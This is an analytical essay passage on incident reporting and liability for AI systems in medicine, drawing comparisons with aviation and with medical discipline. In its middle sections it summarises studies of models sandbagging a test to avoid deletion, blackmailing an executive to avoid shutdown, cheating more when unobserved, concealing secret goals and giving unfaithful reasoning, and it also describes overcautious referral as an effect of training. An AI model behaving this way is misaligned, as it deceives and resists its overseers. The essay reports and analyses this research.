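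Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show how much it matters whether one counts database entries or the harmful conversations they describe. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news stories, for chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. Matching entries rose from two for 2024 to 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries described very large groups of people.

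Neither increase proves that chatbots became more dangerous, since more people were using them and more journalists were writing about them. Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating separately how much harm occurred and how many people were exposed to the risk. If harm doubles while the number of users triples, the risk per user falls by a third. Developers have the usage figures, but the public usually doesn't, and neither law requires a public register of incidents from which anyone could calculate rates.

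### Whom the protections should cover

A model can't lose its licence or its reputation, so it doesn't need a just culture. The substitution test isn't informative for a model either, because another copy of the same version would behave in much the same way. The test is still useful for the people around the model. If most engineers would have released an update after seeing the same evaluation results, the evaluations are at fault, and dismissing one engineer won't help.

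California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and, in November 2026, sued it over the Hugging Face breach, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Other developers may conclude from this that it is safer to disclose as little as possible. The European Commission has tried to reassure developers that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. However, a lawyer could still use the facts in the report.

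Some of aviation's protections would transfer well to AI. Employees at AI companies are now in the same position as the nurse who notices the wrong outlet, and they need protection from retaliation. SB 53 lets some of them report confidentially. It would also help to have a separate body that collects reports but can't punish anyone, as NASA does for aviation. Anonymity would work less well for companies. There are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which one a report described. It would be more realistic to keep the details secret until the developer has fixed the flaw and then publish them.

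It would be reasonable to waive penalties for a near miss that a company reports promptly, on the same narrow terms that pilots get. Extending the waiver to actual harm would go well beyond what aviation offers and leave the injured person worse off. Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to encourage reporting that concede less. A company could send a short notice while it deals with the emergency and a full account afterwards, and combine minor events into anonymous totals.

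Regulators also need enough information to tell a mistake from recklessness. OpenAI let researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the July breach. Mission Local reports that the researchers could study only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly to what it knew. A hospital would need that kind of evidence before deciding whether to support or discipline a member of staff.

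### Models that report their own faults

Software can report many incidents that people don't. Developers run quick filters on conversations as they happen, slower checks on the conversations those filters flag, and periodic searches through stored logs. People still catch many incidents that the software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

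A model could also report its own faults. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a second message after each answer, listing its instructions and saying whether it had followed them. Training rewarded this confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault didn't reduce the reward for the answer. Pilots who report to NASA get similar protection. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of runs.

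To interpret that figure, we also need to know how often the model misbehaved. If it broke the rules in half of the runs, it failed to confess about 9% of its breaches. If it broke them in a tenth of the runs, it failed to confess 44%. The researchers thought that most of the missing confessions occurred because the model didn't recognise that it had done anything wrong, just as a nurse won't report a dose they don't know was too high.

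*Spilling the Beans* (Chloe Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether honesty about small things carries over to bigger ones. The researchers trained models to admit factual errors in simple questions and answers, then told them to pursue a secret harmful goal during a longer task and questioned them about it afterwards. From the models' answers alone, the researchers could identify nearly all the runs with a secret goal (a score of 0.98 out of 1). Without the training, the models lied and the score was 0. But the secret goals were in the models' instructions, so the models only had to reveal something they had just read. A fault that came from training might be much harder for a model to notice.

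### A developer's post-mortem as a case review

In April 2026 Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a detailed account of why its programming assistant, Claude Code, had got worse for some users. Like a hospital's case review, it includes a timeline, causes and a list of actions. There were three causes, none of which was the underlying model. Nobody was physically hurt, but a medical AI assistant could fail in the same way.

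| Change | In effect | What went wrong | Why nobody stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the answers less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Old reasoning cleared when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept clearing it on every turn, so the assistant became forgetful and repetitive | The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
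| New instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | The quality of the code fell | Several weeks of testing had shown no loss |

Users reported the problem. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and its own tests didn't reproduce the faults. Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints seemed to describe one vague decline. A hospital might similarly fail to see a pattern if a new drug label, a broken pump and a change of shift all caused dosing errors in the same month. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised the company for leaving users without an explanation for seven weeks, during which many assumed they were doing something wrong.

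To find the third cause, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the standing instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop from the line about short replies. An effect this small is hard to detect. If the assistant normally succeeds at 80% of tasks and the line lowers that to 77%, a test would need nearly 3,000 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks. Testing several lines on several tests will also produce some drops by chance, but this one appeared in both models Anthropic tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

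Anthropic also checked whether an automated reviewer could have caught the memory bug. Given the faulty change and the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is useful but biased, because Anthropic already knew there was a bug to find. A fairer trial would mix the faulty change with a few hundred harmless ones and count the false alarms.

The actions Anthropic promised vary in strength, as a hospital's do. Releasing changes gradually should limit the damage even if everyone misses the fault. Running a broad set of tests after every change to the instructions should catch some faults before release. Adding guidance to a file that its programming tools read is a weaker action, closer to sending staff a memo. The main weakness is that Anthropic investigated itself, whereas in a surgeons' meeting a consultant who didn't treat the patient presents the case.

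### Running the case again

An investigator can restore the case a model handled and repeat the task, changing one thing at a time, such as removing one line of the input. Hospitals can't do this with a doctor. After a death, reviewers can only guess whether the doctor would have made the same decision with a clearer label or after a night's sleep.

Rerunning a case once isn't enough, because a model's answers vary. If a dangerous error appears in one run out of 50, an investigator would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. To test a possible cause, the investigator has to compare error rates. Suppose a prescription renewal system wrongly approves a blood thinner in 12 of 200 reruns, but in only two of 200 after the investigator removes an instruction to avoid unnecessary escalations. The instruction is very probably one of the causes, but it can't be the only one, since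 two errors remain.

To replay a case, the investigator needs the exact model version, its instructions and everything the tools returned at the time, because a rerun with an updated drug database is a different case. Replay allows a fairer judgement than Caplan's anaesthetists could make, because the investigator can give the case to a reviewing model as many times as necessary without revealing how it ended.

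The repair can be just as quick. A supplier can correct an instruction for every hospital on its service in an afternoon, whereas hospitals needed two alerts and five years to deal with their air outlets. A bad repair spreads equally fast, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update. Copies of a model that hospitals run themselves stay unrepaired until someone updates them.

### Asking the model why

Reviewers usually start by asking the doctor what they were thinking. A model will also answer fluently, but its answer may have little to do with what happened inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of internal features approximated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying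 the one.

A model's written reasoning is more useful but still incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year, mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but a reviewer would need to measure this before relying on it.

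Doctors don't always know their own reasons either. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory rather than a memory of what caused it. But a doctor at least remembers the patient, and colleagues can compare the explanation with years of other decisions. A model asked the next day has only the transcript, so it is in much the same position as any other reader.

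An investigator can still use the model's explanation as a suggestion about what to test. If the explanation cites regular refills in the pharmacy record as the reason for renewing the blood thinner, the investigator can remove the refills and run the case again. If the model no longer renews the prescription, the refills mattered. If it still does, the explanation may be wrong, or something else in the record may have been enough by itself to lead to the renewal, and the investigator has to remove that too.

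## Who answers when a model does harm

Suppose the reruns show that an instruction to avoid unnecessary escalations led a system to renew a blood thinner for a patient who then bled badly. The supplier can correct the instruction the same afternoon, but the patient may be off work for months, and other patients may reasonably ask what will make the supplier more careful next time. When a doctor causes harm, malpractice law and professional discipline are supposed to compensate the patient and make doctors more careful. They also give doctors a reason to take milder checks seriously, since a surgeon who keeps ignoring bad audit results knows that a regulator may eventually investigate.

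### What a doctor can lose

In the UK, a tribunal can put conditions on a doctor's practice, such as working only under supervision. It can also suspend the doctor for up to 12 months or strike them off the register, and a struck-off doctor must wait five years before applying to return. If the danger seems urgent, an interim tribunal can suspend a doctor for up to 18 months while the GMC investigates. The official purpose of these measures is to protect the public, not to punish, though doctors may still experience them as punishment.

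The record then stays with the doctor. The UK register is public and shows current restrictions. In the United States each state licenses its own doctors, and one who lost a licence in one state could once move to another and start again. Congress responded by creating the National Practitioner Data Bank, which opened in 1990 and records malpractice payments and serious disciplinary actions nationwide. Hospitals must check it before they grant a doctor privileges and every two years afterwards, but the public can't look up individual doctors in it.

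An injured patient can also sue. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from an American malpractice insurance programme for nurses, lists what the patient must prove: that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it (usually through negligence), that they were injured, and that the breach caused the injury. An insurer or employer usually pays, so the doctor mostly loses time, sleep and reputation.

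### Whether the threat improves care

In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and mostly didn't find that patients do better where suing is easier, the pattern we would expect if fear of lawsuits made doctors careful. Of 20 studies of patients' deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association with the risk of being sued, and the other five found only limited evidence of one.

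Most such studies compare a threat of lawsuits with a slightly weaker one, for example before and after a state limits damages, so they can't show what would happen if the threat disappeared. *Defensive Medicine* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, came closer by studying American military hospitals, where service members can't sue for negligence but their families can. Immunity from lawsuits appeared to cut spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

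The threat of a malpractice claim may be weak because negligence so rarely leads to one. In a study of New York hospitals published in 1991, Russell Localio and colleagues identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, only eight of whom had filed a claim. After weighting to represent the whole state, that came to about 1.5%. A doctor could be careless for years without facing a claim, or face one after a bad outcome despite having been careful.

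Sanctions also change practice in unwanted ways. Tom Bourne and colleagues (2015) surveyed British doctors about complaints. More than 80% reported hedging, such as ordering tests the patient didn't need, and nearly half reported avoiding difficult patients or procedures. Only about 8% of the doctors invited completed the survey, and those with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond, so the true figures may be much lower. Researchers have studied lawsuits more than the loss of a licence, though doctors may well fear losing their licence more.

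The case for holding doctors accountable must rest on more than deterrence. Accountability also removes dangerous doctors from practice and gives injured patients someone to hold responsible. A model could in principle replace a doctor without any of these functions carrying over, so each needs to be addressed separately.

### Threatening a model, or its maker

A deployed model has no career, savings or reputation to lose, and it can't become more careful after seeing a colleague disgraced. A developer can write a threat into its instructions, but this may backfire. OpenAI's o3, for example, deliberately failed a chemistry test after finding a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, describes an experiment in which models could learn from a fictional company's email that an executive was having an affair and was about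 to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers designed the scenario to provoke this, and the models are now old, but a threat is a poor safety measure if it gives a system a reason to conceal or resist.

Penalising bad answers during training changes the model rather than deterring it, and can produce a version of defensive practice. If training penalises every harmful answer but never a uselessly cautious one, the model will learn to refer everyone to a doctor. A company that fears lawsuits can get the same result by tightening its filters.

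Fines and damages can at least give the company a reason to take care. The medical evidence is a reason not to expect too much from them, but the threat to a developer may be more credible because a single fault can injure many people and logs can show that they all received the same bad advice. A negligent doctor who injures one patient will usually face no claim. If one error injured 1,000 patients and they sued as rarely as those in Localio's study, there would still be about 15 claims, enough for a lawyer to notice that they had something in common.

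### Professional norms without a profession

Doctors are also careful for reasons that have little to do with sanctions. Years of training among other doctors teach them to check a dose at three in the morning when nobody would know if they didn't. Anthropic has tried to give its models something similar. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct it trains for. In it, Anthropic asks the model to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways its position differs. The standards include doing careful work that nobody will check, admitting mistakes and knowing the limits of one's expertise.

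Kennedy and colleagues found that supervisors looked for something similar in trainees. The constitution also says that the comparison with a human professional is imperfect. For example, Claude often can't verify whom it is talking to, and its copies make the same mistakes.

Training in norms could achieve much of what fear achieves badly. Norms apply in every conversation, including those no auditor will read, and don't push a model towards hiding its errors. But writing down a standard doesn't ensure that the model has learned it. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when told that the task measured its behaviour, whereas a professional who worked carefully whether or not anyone checked would have behaved the same either way.

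Enforcement differs too. The GMC writes the standards for British doctors, doctors can't rewrite them, and a tribunal can apply them against a doctor's wishes. Anthropic writes the constitution, trains the model on it and largely judges the results. The constitution is still useful to outsiders because it commits the company to a public standard that an auditor can test the model against. A hospital could, for example, leave a blood result out of a set of cases and count how often the system reported that it was missing, though neither the standard nor the test would help a patient who had already been hurt.

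### Taking a model out of use

David Studdert and colleagues (2019) followed about 480,000 American doctors and found that the 2% with two or more paid malpractice claims accounted for 39% of all paid claims. More than 90% of doctors with at least five claims were still practising. Some worked in specialties where lawsuits are common, and a paid claim doesn't prove incompetence, but the figures suggest that medicine often doesn't remove doctors with bad records.

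Withdrawing a model is quicker and more complete than striking off a doctor. The owner can switch off every copy on its own service within minutes, and the model can't appeal or move to another state. But everyone who depends on the model loses it. Striking off a family doctor might leave 2,000 patients looking for another. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, for commercial reasons, not because of a safety order, so many users objected that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

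Suddenly withdrawing a service can endanger its patients. Suppose a service renews prescriptions for 20,000 patients a month and makes a dangerous error for one in every 1,000, or 20 a month. If a regulator shut it down and only 1% of its patients ran out of medicine, that would be 200 people. Whether that is worse than the 20 errors depends on the drugs, because running out of a blood thinner could cause a stroke, while running out of an antihistamine is a nuisance.

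Partial restrictions are therefore more useful, and they are easier to enforce on software than on doctors. A tribunal that bars a doctor from prescribing a drug relies on the doctor to obey and on somebody to check. A developer can block one drug, or all patients over 80, in every copy of the software at once. Utah has already taken flecainide off Doctronic's list without stopping the rest of the service.

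The public record is harder to reproduce for AI models. A struck-off doctor keeps the same identity, but a company can retire a model and release a successor with a different name, much of the same training data and perhaps the same fault. Its owners could also close the company and open another. The Cicero Institute's model bill for licensing AI services requires criminal background checks on anyone who owns at least 10% of an applicant, but it doesn't itself require applicants to disclose whether those owners previously ran a service that lost its licence. *The AI Medical Services Act*, the institute's earlier draft, suggested that insurers might waive questions about malpractice history because they "do not apply to software". The August version no longer includes that example. A useful register would connect each model to its predecessors and each company to its owners, so that a hospital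 could check their histories.

### Who may stop a pilot in Utah

In April 2026, Utah had to consider whether to stop a system before it had seriously harmed anyone. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for an immediate suspension. It complained that it had learned of the state's agreement with Doctronic only after the service was running. Board members also argued that at every refill a clinician must reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects and new interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without this may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

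The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It said that a physician was still checking every renewal before it went out, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that patients had to see a physician at regular intervals. It also said that the board's role was advisory and that the AI office kept "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if safety benchmarks weren't met. The officials added that the letter, signed by 11 of the board's 14 members, should have come out of a public meeting.

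The state probably had the better argument on whether to suspend the pilot immediately. While physicians approved every prescription, continuing the pilot exposed patients to fairly little extra risk, and the danger mostly lay in later phases. The board's complaint about consultation was stronger. Within weeks the AI office itself was recommending tighter rules for several drugs on the list, and a board of clinicians exists to spot that sort of problem.

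One merit of the arrangement is that everyone in Utah knows which office can stop Doctronic, whereas at Bristol each body thought another was watching the surgeons. But that office also made the agreement, and its mandate is to run such trials. The contract sets no level of agreement or safety below which the office must act, so "if benchmarks are not met" leaves it a great deal of discretion. The officials denied having any financial interest in the outcome, and nothing suggests otherwise, but people can still be slow to conclude that their own project has failed. The board may also be biased, since its members belong to professions whose work the system would take over.

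An interim tribunal is a better model than giving either side the final decision. The medical board could be allowed to order a short pause, or a return to full physician review, if it identified a specific danger. An independent panel would then have a week or two to confirm or lift the order. Doctronic's system was already under full review in April, so the board would have had to name the drug or type of patient it was worried about.

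The dispute soon spread beyond Utah. In July, 11 organisations used Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) to ask the federation to push medical boards across the country to oppose AI renewal systems until their legality and safety had been reviewed.

### Finding someone to pay

Stopping a system does not help the people it has already injured. A person or an organisation has to compensate them, and there are four plausible candidates.

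| Candidate | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising clinician | May be the last person able to stop the error, and already has a licence and insurance | May see only what the system recorded, and only briefly |
| Hospital or clinic | Chooses the system, sets it up and sees local results | Can't inspect the weights, and may not hear about updates |
| Developer | Can find the fault and repair every copy | May not control how a hospital uses the system |
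| Named safety officer | Has a career at stake and can refuse to approve a launch | Can't pay large damages, and works for one of the parties |

American rules usually place responsibility on the clinician first. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline the country's doctors. Its 2024 guidance holds the doctor responsible even when a hospital or another employer supplied the AI, according to Law360, a legal news service. Texas lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis and treatment only if they personally review everything it generates before making a clinical decision, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*. In California, the Assembly bill *AB 1979* (2026) would require a licensed professional to use independent judgement before approving a decision based on a system's output.

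Making the doctor answerable for a model's errors gives the patient a named person to hold responsible and the doctor a reason to check the model's output. But doctors who defer to the model often miss its errors, and may still take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish named this injustice in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its maker, even if that person had little control over what happened.

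A physician may check one prescription renewal every five minutes, using a patient history that an AI system wrote. It seems fair to hold the physician responsible for approving a renewal if the history mentions bleeding, but unfair if the system never asked about bleeding.

Courts have already considered claims against hospitals and software companies. The American Council on Science and Health summarises a legal review of 51 cases involving software with a human in the loop. Patients harmed by defective software may bring product liability claims against its developers and sue hospitals over how they chose, maintained or updated it. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court allowed a claim that a badly designed screen in drug-management software had misled physicians.

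That case concerned a screen that a jury could look at, whereas a patient harmed by a language model may have to show what was wrong with its billions of parameters. The NSO slides also raise the question of whether a developer owes patients a duty at all when a clinician stands between them, and note little evidence so far of software-related claims. European law is becoming more favourable to patients. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law, software counts as a product, so the injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

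In England, two NHS safety standards, one for manufacturers of health software and one for organisations that use it, each require a named clinical safety officer. The officer must be a registered clinician with suitable training, and is responsible for overseeing the hazard log and approving the written case that the product is safe enough. Because the officer could in theory lose their registration for approving something reckless, the arrangement restores a little of the personal stake that a model lacks. It works best before launch. After an injury, a company could easily shift the blame onto its safety officer, so an officer who objected needs a record of the objection and protection from dismissal.

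### Liability that moves with control

Bressman and colleagues, whose licensing plan treats AI systems somewhat like clinicians, propose that liability shift as a system becomes more autonomous. Utah's three phases illustrate why. A physician who approves every renewal can reasonably answer for many of the errors. But when physicians check only a tenth of renewals afterward, no doctor has seen the rest, so the company that runs the system is the only sensible defendant.

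The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, reached a similar view in a liability brief released on 29 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a commentary by the physician Azra Bihorac, the brief bases each party's accountability on its authority, access to information and ability to prevent or limit the harm. Developers answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

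These tests would divide the blame for the blood thinner sensibly. The company that wrote the instruction about escalations would bear most of it. A clinic that had ignored complaints about similar renewals would bear some, as would a reviewer who had overlooked a recorded bleed. But the patient doesn't know any of this at the start, and might have to sue all three while each blames the others. It would be better to let the patient recover everything from one of them, probably the company operating the system, because it has the logs and can buy insurance. That company could then recover shares from the others.

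### Licensing a company as the provider

The Cicero Institute's bill goes furthest towards putting one company in that position. When a patient reasonably relies on a licensed AI service, the bill creates a provider–patient relationship, with a duty of care and civil liability, which settles the question of duty that the NSO slides left open. The company must meet the standard of a prudent human clinician in the same specialty, and the state can reprimand it, fine it, or restrict, suspend or revoke its licence. People can also sue the makers of unregulated health apps, so the Cicero Institute's summary of the bill overstates the difference when it argues that patients harmed by a licensed service would have recourse that users of those apps lack. But compulsory insurance does make it more likely that a successful claim gets paid.

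The insurance required by the bill could be far too small. Cover must be similar to a human specialist's, adjusted for the number of patients, and the bill gives as an example $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. That may be enough for a surgeon. But if one faulty update injured 200 patients and each had losses of $500,000, the claims would total $100 million and the policy would pay $15,000 per patient. The bill also requires a bond of at least $50,000, which would add at least $250 per patient. A state that adopted the bill would need to set cover much higher than in the example to account for the number of patients.

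Other parts of the bill reduce companies' exposure to liability. During the provisional period, the bill caps damages for pain and suffering unless the company was grossly negligent, reckless or worse. The cap most reduces compensation for people with little income to lose, such as children and retired people. Each company must have a medical director, but holding the post doesn't by itself make that doctor liable for what the system does. This protects the director from taking the blame for failures they had little control over, but it also leaves no clinician with much at stake.

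The bill also restrains the regulator. A new general rule that materially limits what AI providers may do needs six votes from a nine-member advisory board, whose members the governor can dismiss at any time. No other licensing board may restrict the use of a licensed service, so a medical board in Utah's position would have even less power than Utah's board has now. If a company loses its licence, its wind-down plan must move patients' records to a new custodian within 72 hours and keep its insurance running, but the bill's listed requirements don't include a replacement clinician.

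No state has enacted the plan. Versions introduced in Idaho and Iowa in 2026 didn't pass, according to Nonalgorithmic. Iowa's version, *House Study Bill 766*, would have set up a board of autonomous medical practice. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates conservative model laws, has posted a nearly identical draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for its members to debate, so more states will probably consider similar bills.

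### What the doctors' organisations want

The AMA opposes making AI a provider, but policies it adopted in June 2026 accept AI as an assistive tool that does not make decisions autonomously. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* adds that the tools should work as part of a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician. A framework reported in August in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) states that doctors must remain central to care.

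On 13 October the AMA published rules for systems that take over clinical functions. Under these rules, systems should earn authority through evidence and keep it by performing well. The document uses the word "licensure", but a footnote defines it as permission for a system to work in a particular clinical role, and expressly not a licence to practise medicine. A policy adopted in November made this distinction explicit, and the AMA announced it under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

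Doctors have an economic interest in keeping that boundary, as the Cicero Institute often points out, and AI companies have one in removing it. Bihorac defends it on better grounds than money, arguing that a physician's licence binds a person whom others can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice. When a company holds the licence, software makes the decision and the law shields the only physician involved. An injured patient may care less about the word "licence" than about who carries the insurance, and the AMA's principles leave that question less settled than the Cicero Institute's bill does.

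The state medical boards have yet to settle their position. Their federation set up a group in May to write a report and draft recommendations or model guidelines on regulating AI in medical practice, according to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026). Its 2024 guidance advised physicians to use AI only as a supplement and not to let chatbots replace their direct contact with patients, according to Akin Gump's *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024). That guidance assumes a doctor is involved in every case. If Doctronic reaches its third phase, at least nine renewals in ten will go out without a doctor seeing them, and a medical board seeking to hold someone responsible for one of those renewals would have no licence to act against.
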